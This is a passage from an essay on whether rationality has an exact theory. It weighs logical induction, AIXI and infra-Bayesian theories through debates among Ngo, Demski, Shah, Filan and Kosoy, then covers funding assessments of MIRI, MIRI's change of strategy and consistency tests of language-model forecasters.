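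The results count heavily against that alternative. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that ten independently desirable features of reasoning about logic follow from one condition, and no political theorist can prove the same about a free society. Demski rejected the alternative too. But the results don't settle whether a theory of rationality would be more like electromagnetism or population genetics, because both have exact equations. The two fields differ in how closely their equations fit real cases, and theorems about idealised reasoners can't establish how closely a theory of rationality would fit real ones.

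### The pool of traders and the charge of brute force

Ngo argued that AIXI is not a simple theory of intelligence, just as physics is not a simple theory of biology. Everything an organism does follows from physics, but physics doesn't explain what is special about organisms. Similarly, AIXI's exhaustive search explains little about what intelligence consists of.

Ngo's exclusion would also cover the program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, which pools every efficient trader into what *Logical Induction* calls a "supertrader".

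It doesn't apply to the criterion, which refers to every efficient trader but doesn't require anyone to run them. Cryptographers similarly define a secure cipher by requiring that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing, and that doesn't make the definition a brute-force method of encryption. The proofs don't rely on enumeration either, since each needs only one small trader. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a trader that can profit when a sentence and its double negation have different prices, without using the sentence's meaning. This explains why the prices respect logic, and it would do so even for a logical inductor that worked in a completely different way.

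Demski pointed out that someone might know exactly how to build an agent without being able to predict, even roughly, what it would do. The supertrader is a recipe of this kind, while the theorems about the logical induction criterion predict some properties of every reasoner that meets it, however it is built.

Part of Ngo's complaint still holds, though. A logical inductor that receives theorems of Peano arithmetic gets only a list of facts such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", yet it eventually develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic. If it receives theorems of set theory instead, it does the same for sets. *Logical Induction* calls this "perhaps remarkable". But a method that works for any subject doesn't explain how mathematicians choose good concepts or decide which problem to think about next. The criterion is therefore not brute force as a standard for beliefs, but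 we can learn very little from it about how intelligent minds manage to meet such a standard.

### Ngo and Demski on perfect rationality

In their 2020 exchange, Ngo distinguished between understanding how a concept functions and understanding its nature. Physicists could work out how voltage, current and resistance are related in a circuit without knowing the nature of electricity, which turned out to be a flow of electrons. Ngo had thought that MIRI researchers were studying how intelligence functions, but he now took them to be looking for its nature.

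Ngo objected to AIXI, logical inductors and decision theory as attempts to find the nature of intelligence by asking what happens as it increases without limit. Einstein's thought experiments about very high speeds worked this way, but Ngo doubted that the same method would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. A biologist could have started from a rough idea of fitness and considered organisms that lived forever or had unlimited numbers of children, but Ngo thought such extreme cases make no sense even now that the theory is known. He allowed that Malthus, who studied what happens to populations in the long run, might be a counterexample. If perfect rationality is like perfect fitness, studying it is a mistake, and researchers would do better to study how intelligence works in existing minds and machines.

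Demski shared some of these doubts. He had recently been working on agents that fall short of full agency, and he granted that research on the foundations of agency might have overemphasized the limit. But he thought Ngo had put logical induction in the wrong group, because he saw its main contribution as making rationality more bounded. In his view, it treats rationality as a way of improving rather than an ideal to approach, and it singles out one way of becoming more coherent over time.

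Demski also conceded that logical induction still needs massive computing power, because the field has tended to start with idealised rationality and then try to make it realistic. Ngo replied that this can't work if the idealisation is incoherent. He argued that if AIXI isn't worth studying, then AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs with limited length and running time, probably isn't either. Demski agreed about AIXItl, which he thought forced an uncomputable idea into a computable form, but said that logical induction became computable by solving a new problem.

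Demski has the stronger argument about which group logical induction belongs to. AIXI is a finished ideal that no machine can reach, whereas a logical inductor is a program whose beliefs on any day are imperfect and open to improvement. A theorem also shows that no program can calculate how long to wait for accurate prices, so the reasoner can never determine that it has finished.

But Ngo asked the narrower question of whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, and the mathematics supports his doubt, because logical inductors can have different beliefs even in the limit. Each inductor's prices converge, and any two inductors that receive the same theorems end up certain of exactly the same sentences. They can still disagree about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. For example, Peano arithmetic can't settle whether it is consistent. If an inductor receives only its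 theorems, non-dogmatism requires the final price of the claim that it is consistent to be between $0 and $1 but doesn't determine the price. A trader that starts with most of the money in the market, as in Garrabrant's five-and-ten example, could hold the price near 20 cents in one inductor and near 90 cents in another. An inductor that receives the theorems of set theory, which proves the claim, would settle on $1.

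Demski's description of logical induction as a theory of improvement also needs qualifying. The criterion applies to an infinite sequence of prices and doesn't rank sequences that satisfy it, so it can't be used to decide which of two logical inductors has reasoned better by a given day. Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence does allow such comparisons between agents, but it has no proven highest score.

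### Hardware and other arbitrary limits

Filan's comparison with electromagnetism already allows for some untidiness. Maxwell's equations are neat, but to apply them inside glass, a physicist also needs the glass's permittivity, which comes from materials science. A theory of bounded rationality could likewise be exact and still need information about the particular reasoner.

Demski replied that there is more untidiness than this. AIXI already depends heavily on the choice of programming language, and any theory that doesn't ignore polynomial differences in running time will depend on the hardware as well. For example, a program that checks whether a string of n letters reads the same backwards takes a number of steps proportional to n on a machine with two memory tapes. On a machine with one tape, it has to move back and forth, and the number of steps grows as n². If a criterion protected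 a reasoner only from traders whose running time is proportional to n, whether it covered a trader that runs this check would depend on the machine.

The logical induction criterion avoids this by admitting traders with any polynomial running time, since n and n² are both polynomials. But it then treats a trader that needs n steps and one that needs n¹⁰⁰ as equally efficient, although no physical computer could finish running the second even when n is only 10. Even this limit may depend on the hardware. A quantum computer can factor large numbers in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that an ordinary computer can't. A quantum trader might therefore be able to exploit prices that no ordinary efficient trader can.

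Filan admitted that AIXI's dependence on language troubled him. He hoped for a way to specify the available computing power more precisely than "polynomial", so that it could be an input to the theory, somewhat like permittivity. But physicists put permittivity into fixed equations, whereas changing the hardware changes which rival strategies the reasoner must withstand, and so changes the standard itself. Demski concluded that he and Filan disagreed about how subjective a theory of rationality should be.

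A similar argument took place over matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns each. Cleverer algorithms take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the three methods take about 1 billion, 250 million and 16 million steps respectively. The faster algorithms are far more complicated, and a commenter argued that better methods may be messier for intelligence too.

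Kosoy answered that there are two likely possibilities for matrix multiplication. There may be a best achievable exponent, with an algorithm and a proof simple enough for mathematicians to understand, or there may be an endless series of better and more complicated algorithms, with an understandable proof that the series never ends. She argued that there would be a theory of matrix multiplication in either case, and expected the same of intelligence. This is a good defence of definability but not of uniqueness, because in the second case there would be no ideal method, and the theory would describe how performance improves with complexity and resources.

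In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr reaches a related conclusion from a different starting point. She defends the study of perfectly rational beings with unlimited computing power. Critics complain that the norms for such beings seem pointless because no human can satisfy them. Carr replies that the norms of rationality resemble the rules of a library. One rule is to return books on time, and another is to pay the fine if you didn't. Similarly, one norm of rationality might be never to forget evidence, and another might be to believe whatever the evidence you remember supports if you have forgotten some. What a person ought to do depends on an ordering from better to worse and on which circumstances count as fixed.

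Carr argues that for limited reasoners, both of these are partly a matter of convention. Her clearest example is a man who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, yet people would say that he isn't justified. Following Sinan Dogramaci, Carr explains this by the need to trust what other people report, which requires a small set of shared rules that everyone can follow and check. Many different sets would serve equally well. There is also no principled way to choose which limits excuse a reasoner. Philosophers usually forgive slow thinking and bad memory but not wishful thinking, although all of these are common to human beings and can improve with effort. If no limits are treated as fixed, these arbitrary choices disappear. Carr concludes that only the norms for unlimited reasoners are free of convention, and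 that theories of limited reasoners must include those norms.

Logical induction does better than human norms by this test. It has no list of approved steps, so a reasoner may be confident of the four-squares theorem before it has a proof, provided that efficient traders can't exploit its prices. This removes the conventions that exist to help people trust each other. But someone still has to choose which limits to hold fixed, by deciding which traders count as efficient and which axioms the theorems come from. Exploitability is also only one measure of how far a limited reasoner is from coherence. Some of the philosophers Carr discusses instead use the numerical distance between a person's probabilities and the ideal ones.

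Her solution isn't available to a realist about embedded agents. By Gödel's theorem, no program can have an unlimited reasoner's beliefs about arithmetic. Kosoy argued further that a theory of rationality shouldn't go beyond what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. If someone sold a box that supposedly answered every question about whether a program will eventually stop, no series of tests that a computer could carry out would justify growing certainty that the box works. She concluded that, from the point of view of any computable mind, the world contains only computable processes.

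If Carr and Kosoy are both right, the realist has to choose between a standard that no embedded agent can meet and one that depends on an arbitrary choice of limits. The second kind of standard can still be useful and exact, but it is hard to describe it as the unique ideal of rationality.

### Kosoy's case for convergence

Kosoy expects a simple theory of intelligence because such a theory is about all possible minds. She compares it to other sciences. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets, but people do expect a fairly simple theory of how continents form and a very simple theory of fundamental physics, which is the only one of its kind. A human brain is like Africa because it is full of evolutionary accidents. She added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, since it determines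 how to find the correct theory of physics.

This argument makes a simple theory of minds in general more plausible, but it doesn't show that the theory will describe a single best kind of mind. The theory of continents covers all sorts of coastlines without implying that continents tend towards one shape. Her conjecture that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on the type that infra-Bayesian physicalism describes is therefore a much stronger claim and needs separate support.

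One kind of support would be a proof that other types of mind are at some disadvantage. A reasoner whose prices violate the logical induction criterion loses money, at least on paper, to an efficiently computable trader. Nobody has identified a similar disadvantage for agents that aren't physicalists, and Kosoy and Appel suggested in 2021 that humans are not physicalists. There is still no theorem that a physicalist agent would learn well enough to outperform one that treats itself as separate from the world. The "type" of mind has also changed since Kosoy made the conjecture, because the original version obeyed the monotonicity principle and the 2025 version doesn't have to.

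Agreement between independently developed theories would be another kind of support, as it was for computability. The theories agree on some points. Infra-Bayesian agents and the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues both learn to take one box when Newcomb's problem repeats. Logical inductors and infra-Bayesian agents can both exploit a partial pattern without modeling everything else. But the theories mostly answer different questions, so they could have contradicted each other in only a few cases.

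When the two theories do address the same question, they can disagree. Suppose someone offers tickets that pay $1 if a certain sentence is true, and no proof or pattern bears on whether it is. A logical inductor always has a price, perhaps 40 cents, at which it will either buy or sell. An infra-Bayesian agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the sentence would pay nothing for a ticket and wouldn't sell one for less than $1. In the five-and-ten problem, a decision rule built on a logical inductor may take the $5 forever without violating the logical induction criterion, while a physicalist agent that leaves its own action open takes the $10.

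The philosopher of science John Norton has an argument that favours the infra-Bayesian in the case of the ticket. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) imagines having no evidence about which of a large number of possibilities is true. With 1,000 possibilities, a probability of 0.1% for each seems suitably neutral. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the reasoner must be 99.9% sure that any given possibility is false, despite having no evidence. Norton points out that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen reasoned this way to explain why there is something instead of nothing. Van Inwagen argued that an empty world is as improbable as anything can be, because there is only one way for nothing to exist and very many ways for something to exist.

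A set of probabilities avoids this result, but Norton also objects to that solution, because it gives up the core of probability theory, the rule that probabilities add, and leaves a language flexible enough to fit whatever answer seems right in a particular case. Infra-Bayesians give up that rule on purpose, so losing it shouldn't worry them. But the flexibility should, because their theory doesn't determine which set of probabilities an agent should use for a single unfamiliar decision.

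Researchers who study logical uncertainty haven't converged either. *Logical Induction* acknowledged in 2016 that there was no consensus on what form good reasoning under it should take. Some logicians distinguish several kinds of knowledge, some computer scientists design programs that decide what to think about next, and some mathematicians look for probabilistic answers to particular numerical problems. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* introduces logical induction to mathematicians as "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to statements without a proof.

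### Whether any logic of induction is universal

Norton's main thesis, which concerns inductive logics in general, challenges realism more directly. He argues that no formal rule for learning from experience works everywhere, and that an inference is always justified by some fact about its subject matter.

He gives the example of Marie Curie, who isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, looked at its crystals, and announced what radium chloride crystals look like in general. She didn't conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, although all of her sample was. Chemists had established in the nineteenth century that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, and this principle, rather than any rule about the form of the inference, explains the difference.

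Galileo's law of falling bodies shows how a background fact can determine which rule to infer from data. In successive equal intervals of time, a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Many rules could continue that series. But Galileo had no standard clock and picked his interval arbitrarily, so the pattern presumably didn't depend on it. If the interval doubles, the distances become 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Norton reports that only laws in which the total distance grows as some power p of the time have this property. The first two distances then determine the power, since their ratio is 2ᵖ − 1, which equals 3 only if p = 2. One physical assumption and two measurements are enough to fix the law, and Norton argues that neither a principle of simplicity nor Bayes' theorem adds anything.

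Norton's general argument has two premises. The first is that an inductive inference rules out something logically compatible with the evidence, so it would fail in some possible situations and is justified only if the actual situation isn't one of them. The second is that no single fact about the world justifies all inductive inferences. John Stuart Mill's claim that nature is uniform, for example, is either false or empty. Norton concludes that all induction is local.

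Suppose that a logical inductor watches a program print 1, 3, 5 and 7. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine the inductor's price for "the next number is 9", because it doesn't constrain any finite set of prices. If the program prints odd numbers forever, every logical inductor will eventually learn to predict them. This guarantee needs no background fact about the program, because it doesn't justify any particular prediction at a particular time. But an actual logical inductor has to set a price for the fifth number, and that price depends on which traders its own algorithm happens to list first. The order of the list therefore guides the prediction, as facts about crystals and falling bodies do in Norton's account, but nobody chose that order because it reflects facts about the program.

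Norton's argument and the theorems are therefore compatible. The theorems give a universal standard for learning in the long run, and his argument explains why that standard can't also determine what to believe today. Similarly, infra-Bayesian regret bounds guarantee success against whichever of a learner's hypotheses are true, but they don't determine which hypotheses the learner should have. A realist who wants one correct answer to what a reasoner should believe now, given its evidence, will need something that neither theory contains.

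### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo, whose essay started the dispute, has since written that his position changed "dramatically over the last few years" and that he now endorses something very close to what he had called rationality realism. In particular, he thinks people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He approved of another commenter's picture of a rich field of "thinking-studies" that includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic, Pascal on probability, Chomsky on syntax and Darwin on evolution, but preferred to call it the study of intelligent agency, with game theory as a central example.

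Neither logical induction nor infra-Bayesian physicalism appears among Ngo's reasons for changing his mind, so the change isn't evidence that either theory persuaded a sceptic. The list also includes Darwin, although Ngo had used evolutionary fitness as an example of a concept that resists formal treatment. His new position may therefore be fairly close to what Demski defended in 2020, that a theory of agency could be as good as the theory of evolution without being like the theory of momentum. Ngo added that he would have to reread his essay to work out how close he now is to the view it criticised, and he didn't say whether he now believes in a well-defined limit of perfect rationality.

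## Whether real AI systems can be understood or built with these theories

Ngo originally doubted that an exact theory of rationality exists. Rohin Shah didn't expect the research to affect real AI systems in time, even if such a theory exists. He agreed that researchers could learn more about how idealised agents reason, and he somewhat agreed that this would help people build AI systems they understand better. Much of his 2020 exchange with Filan and Demski was about what stops a theory from affecting real systems.

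### Shah's argument from levels

People build complicated things in layers, and the people working on each layer rely on the one below without thinking about how it works. Shah argued that a group of people can build on an abstraction only if its predictions are extremely precise and accurate, because otherwise everyone working higher up has to keep track of the exceptions. In Shah's example, someone who writes "x + y" in Python can assume that the result will be the sum. Addition in C is what programmers call a leaky abstraction, because the programmer has to remember that a very large sum may not fit in the space the computer reserves for it.

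Logic gates pass this test. It would be hard to explain how a search engine works only in terms of logic gates, but nobody could have built one without them. Evolutionary theory explains why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but that conclusion is a single step from the theory. Shah thought that imprecise theories allow such steps but rarely allow anyone to go further.

His case against relying on MIRI's theories, which he put forward with "weak confidence", has three premises:

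1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems as capable as people are two or more levels above theories of embedded rationality. The theory would first have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the system.
3. Theories of embedded rationality will always be relatively imprecise.

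The logical induction criterion is as exact as any definition in mathematics, so the third premise sounds wrong at first. But Shah also said he would be surprised if such theories came with error bounds narrow enough to be useful. He compared them to theories of why neural networks perform well on data they weren't trained on, which to his knowledge give no tight bounds for the main successes of deep learning.

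Read this way, the premise has held up so far. Logical induction has no useful convergence bounds, and the bounds in infra-Bayesian learning theory are still far too weak for practical use. Ignoring constants, Appel and Kosoy's bound for multi-step tasks guarantees nothing until the number of episodes exceeds S³A, for S states and A actions. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is ten billion episodes. Their algorithm might learn much sooner, but an engineer couldn't rely on that.

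*Something like realism about rationality* adds a possible fourth premise, that even a precise theory is hard to apply to AI systems whose builders didn't use it. This may be the most serious difficulty. The laws of mechanics hold for every bridge, even if its builders had never heard of them, whereas the theorems about logical inductors hold only for reasoners that meet the logical induction criterion. Observing a neural network for a finite time can't establish that it meets this criterion.

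### Filan's two kinds of level

Filan first replied that people build on much looser theories than Shah allowed. He gave the example of the founders of the United States, who drew on a long debate about how a state can secure individual liberty. He also recalled a study in which management advice made companies in developing countries more productive. Shah answered that both examples were one level above the theory.

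Filan then granted that each extra level adds assumptions that can fail independently. If each of seven levels had a 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold less than half the time. But he thought that a mathematical theory with known error margins lets the people at the next level allow for errors. For example, a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the designers of the higher levels expected a few failures.

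Filan also distinguished levels of abstraction from levels of implementation, using the example of a decision theory built on logical induction, which he called unrealistic. The levels of abstraction are the theory of logical induction, the decision theory that depends on it, and a further theory of how several such agents behave together, which depends on the decision theory. The levels of implementation are the machine learning algorithm that approximates the inductor, the numerical software that runs the algorithm, and the chips that run the software. Filan thought MIRI's theories had more levels of implementation below them than levels of abstraction above them. He thought most of the lower levels were unproblematic, except machine learning, because deep learning lacks a good theory. Shah replied that machine learning was the only level he was worried about.

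The example weakens Filan's case more than he suggested. Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent is only one level above the logical inductor it relies on, and it fails even though the inductor meets the logical induction criterion exactly. So an exact theory can still fail to support what is built on it. People can build on it only if it guarantees the particular quantity that the next level needs, which here is a ratio of two tiny prices.

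Oesterheld and colleagues avoided the leak by stating a criterion for choices directly, and they could then prove results about games. But those results are consistent with so many patterns of play that a designer would learn little from them about what two agents will actually do.

### Why Demski wanted the theory anyway

Demski thought Shah was judging theories by the wrong test. Biologists have built on the idea of reproductive fitness, for instance in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Astronomy is very exact but has few industrial uses. Evolutionary theory has few everyday uses partly because evolution is slow, but it would matter a great deal to someone who sent organisms to another planet and hoped their own descendants would settle there. Demski concluded that the question is whether a theory of rationality bears on intelligent machines in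 particular.

He thought that it does because people might well build capable AI "blindly", by applying a lot of computing power and enough tricks, but would need to understand it better to align it with high confidence. The same understanding might also speed up AI development. He took his model of confidence from computer security, where experts look for a safety argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah objected that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality makes such assumptions hard even to state.

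Demski and Shah were closer than this suggests. Demski shared Shah's pessimism about whether the theory would arrive in time, but he worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without it and thought he was well suited to the work. Shah conceded that studying existing systems looks like a worse strategy if people will have to get everything right before some sudden jump in capability, since they couldn't gather evidence beforehand. He still wasn't convinced that MIRI's strategy was right. So, as Demski himself suspected, the practical disagreement depended more on how dangerous the alternatives were than on whether rationality has an exact theory.

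### Kosoy's comparison with cryptography

Kosoy expected an abstract theory of intelligence to help AI engineers the way complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, helps algorithm designers. Complexity theory gives hints about a problem, though not the best practical method for solving it. If a problem takes exponential time, for example, a designer should expect to solve it only for small inputs or special cases. If a problem is in the class NP, a program can at least check a proposed solution quickly.

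Kosoy didn't expect the theory to predict exactly what an agent would do. A prediction almost as good as the agent's own output would need either a similar amount of computing or a better algorithm than the agent's. A commenter objected that people can analyse an algorithm without running it, and can tell that a program will loop forever without getting stuck in the loop themselves. Kosoy agreed that some properties are predictable, and she hoped that these would include safety guarantees.

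Kosoy's model for such guarantees was cryptography, which people used for thousands of years with almost no theory. Claude Shannon then worked out a theory of secrecy that ignored computing limits, and Kosoy suggested that today's learning theory might be at a similar stage. Since the 1960s, cryptographers have shown that many protocols are secure if a small number of well-studied conjectures are true, although a sceptic at that time could have dismissed the field as too messy for theory to help. Most of the conjectures remain unproved, but these results have greatly increased people's confidence in the protocols.

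Ngo thought that a theory of intelligence would be more like the mathematics of evolution, which doesn't help anyone build a better bird. He expected it to yield conclusions such as "agents with more compute will perform better in novel environments", which he didn't think were much use for safety. Kosoy replied that theory is essential for making a new kind of thing from scratch. In Kosoy's example, a carmaker who worked by trial and error might never find out that the car occasionally explodes, because explosions could be too rare to show up in a practical amount of testing.

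Logical induction, like modern cryptography, considers only adversaries with limited computing time. But cryptographers can also estimate how many operations it would take to break a key of a given length, and nobody can make an equivalent estimate for a logical inductor on a given day. Cryptographers also design a protocol so that the proof applies to it, whereas engineers choose a training procedure and then have to investigate the workings of the large neural network it produces. Kosoy's comparison is therefore a good guide to what success would look like if people designed AI systems around the theory, but it gives much less reason to think the theory will help explain existing systems.

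If Shah is right, work on embedded rationality will yield some loose insights, and most of what people learn about making AI safe will come from studying machine learning systems directly. If Demski is right, people will build capable systems before they have the theory, and won't be able to establish with high confidence that those systems are aligned. On Filan's view, a sufficiently exact theory should support several further levels built on top of it, with machine learning as the weak point. Kosoy hoped for impractical algorithms with provable guarantees, followed by practical ones whose guarantees rest on a few conjectures. Infra-Bayesian learning theory has begun to provide the first kind, but its guarantees are about reward, and a system can earn high reward without being safe.

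### What a funder concluded

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an assessment of MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" programme, which included logical uncertainty and decision theory. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the programme, but ended up with the simple argument that people who don't understand how a system ought to reason will make many mistakes in designing it.

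Dewey doubted that the programme would provide the needed understanding. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of an AI system. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker than the usefulness MIRI was claiming. Few AI researchers strongly supported the programme. A year earlier, seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the foundation's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers on it, and their reviews were unfavourable overall.

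He estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to 10% because he thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He still wanted at least some of the work to continue, because few other researchers or funders would support it and it might turn out to matter.

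Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that the programme wasn't aimed at particular failures. He compared the mistakes he feared to the decision by C's designers in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He granted that AIXI had had little influence, partly, he thought, because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He expected a good formal model of logical uncertainty to be useful in the way that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning. Logical induction, which MIRI had published the year before, hasn't become useful in that way.

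Dewey's forecast has held up fairly well. He said much of his remaining hope for the programme came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still neural networks, and they learn from human writing and human feedback, which is close to the approach he preferred. This supports his view of which methods would be productive, but it doesn't establish that those methods make systems safe, which was the reason he gave for preferring them.

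Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after a grant of $500,000 in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the main reason was a very positive review of the work on logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The foundation hadn't previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical research. It was still sceptical because of its other advisers' views, but it now thought the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable was much more robust. The foundation didn't name the reviewer, and one enthusiastic review is better evidence that the mathematics is good than that anyone will be able to use it.

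### Why MIRI reduced this work

MIRI made these foundational problems its main research focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it prioritized new research directions that involved much more engineering. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), listed policy, communications and research as its objectives and considered it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By the end of that year MIRI still supported some alignment research, but it now focused on informing policymakers and the public, and it wanted governments to suspend the most advanced AI research (MIRI, 2024).

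Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, went further. They thought that people shouldn't attempt to align AI until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent. As part of the change of strategy, MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, which had worked on questions like those in *Embedded Agency*. Demski (2024) reported this in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after he lost his own job. He has continued the research elsewhere, including the 2025 work on agents that trust their later selves.

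MIRI's decision supports Shah on timing, especially since MIRI had the most reason to hope he was wrong. But its stated reason was that the field as a whole was moving too slowly, which doesn't imply that logical induction was a mistake or that no theory of embedded agents can exist. Opinions within MIRI also differ. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, speaking only for themselves, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency among AI researchers. If so, the team changed how people think about AI systems, which is the sort of one-level influence that Shah expected, but designing or verifying a system would take more.

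### Betting against language models

The closest counterpart to logical induction's traders in work on real AI systems is a test of language models that make forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to evaluate forecasts about events that are still years away. Since the accuracy of such forecasts can't be checked yet, they checked whether the forecasts were consistent with one another.

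A forecaster that gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning is inconsistent. A bookmaker who never changed these odds would lose an unlimited amount, and so would one whose odds were a hundredth as inconsistent. To measure the size of an inconsistency, Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns log(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The inconsistency score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

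In the election example, the best trade moves the first price from 50% to about 45% and the second from 60% to about 55%, so that they add up to 100%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses about 10.6 cents on the first claim and gains about 11.7 cents on the second. If the candidate loses, the trader gains about 9.6 cents on the first claim and loses about 8.6 cents on the second. The trader makes one cent either way, and Paleka and colleagues counted any guaranteed profit of a cent or more as a failure.

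They wrote ten checks of this kind and applied them to questions from forecasting websites and questions they generated from news articles. Each forecaster answered 5,000 sets of related questions, except one expensive model, which answered fewer. The table gives the results of five checks for o1-mini, an OpenAI model that was then among the best at reasoning. The last column is the correlation, across all forecasters, between inconsistency on that check and forecast error.

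| Check | What consistency requires | o1-mini's failures (websites / news) | Correlation with error (websites / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
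| And-or | The chances of A and of B add up to those of "A or B" and "A and B" | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

Across all ten checks, inconsistency correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. A model's error rate on a standard test of college-level knowledge correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency predicted forecasting ability slightly better than general knowledge did, and the conditional check predicted it much better. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested only a few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models date from 2024, so the failure rates may not hold for newer ones.

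They also tried to improve a forecaster by trading against it. For example, their program asked the model gpt-4o-mini a question and its negation, worked out the prices that the best trader would set, and used these as the new forecasts. It could then repeat the process on its own output. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check that the program used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster can pass some checks without passing others or being accurate. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly but gives no information. It fails the conditional check, because it gives 50% to "A and B" when its other two answers imply 25%.

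The link between this experiment and logical induction is only an analogy. Paleka and colleagues based their measure on Dutch books and on a type of automated market that Robin Hanson introduced in 2002, and their references don't include *Logical Induction*. Their test uses only ten fixed kinds of bet at one moment, and a logical inductor could fail all ten at that moment, because the logical induction criterion constrains it only in the limit.

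Logical induction offers an explanation of why the improved forecaster got no better at forecasting. A logical inductor becomes accurate because the deductive process keeps settling claims, so traders who know something about the answers grow rich. The program of Paleka and colleagues gets no information about how any question turned out, and can only make the model's existing opinions agree with one another. The forecaster that always answers 50% is enough to show, without logical induction, that such agreement doesn't bring accuracy. The experiment does support the practical value of the older theory of coherent probability, which is also an exact standard that no real forecaster meets. Demski made a similar point about Bayesian decision theory when he defended starting from idealised reasoners. There is no comparable test of the newer theories yet, and their direct applications, such as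 Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices, are still small.

### Systems that learned mathematics without the theory

Logical induction is a theory of reasoning about mathematics, but developers did not use it to build the language models that now solve problems many professional mathematicians find hard. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of it mathematical. They then give the network problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust it to make reasoning that leads to correct answers more likely. Neither stage requires a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty.

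This refutes the idea that people need such a definition before they can build a machine that is good at mathematics. Demski had written that people might achieve capable AI blindly, so both he and Shah would have expected the success of language models. That success counts more heavily against Kosoy's comparison with cars, because engineers have made a lot of progress by trial and error. Her point about rare explosions still holds, since a method that produces impressive average performance may leave rare and serious failures undiscovered.

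The success of language models also doesn't imply that no exact theory describes them. Birds flew long before anyone understood aerodynamics, and aerodynamics still explains how they do it. But the logical induction criterion in its original form can't be the theory that describes language models. Suppose a model's computing time for a claim of length n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, and treat its probabilities as prices for bets that pay $1 if the claim is true. Someone could write a program that computes the model's price for the claim "this program outputs 1", then outputs 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. The model's price is then always at least 50 cents away from what the bet pays. A trader could run the same calculation, place a bet that is certain to win, wait for the result and repeat with a slightly longer program. The trader needs only polynomial time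 and its profits have no limit, so the model fails the criterion. At best, the model could satisfy a weaker version that admits only traders with less computing time than it has.

Solving a problem is also different from knowing how far to trust an unproved claim. When a program can check an answer, nobody needs to know how confident the model was. Logical induction concerns the period before any check is available, when a mathematician has to decide whether a conjecture is worth a year's work or an engineer has to decide whether to rely on unverified code. A model's record on checkable problems is some evidence about its judgement in these cases, but weaker evidence, because training never corrected that judgement directly. Judging unproved claims is a natural place where either theory could start to become useful for existing AI systems. The theory would need to provide a test that a model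 can fail in a finite time and that reveals errors missed by ordinary checks of calibration and consistency.
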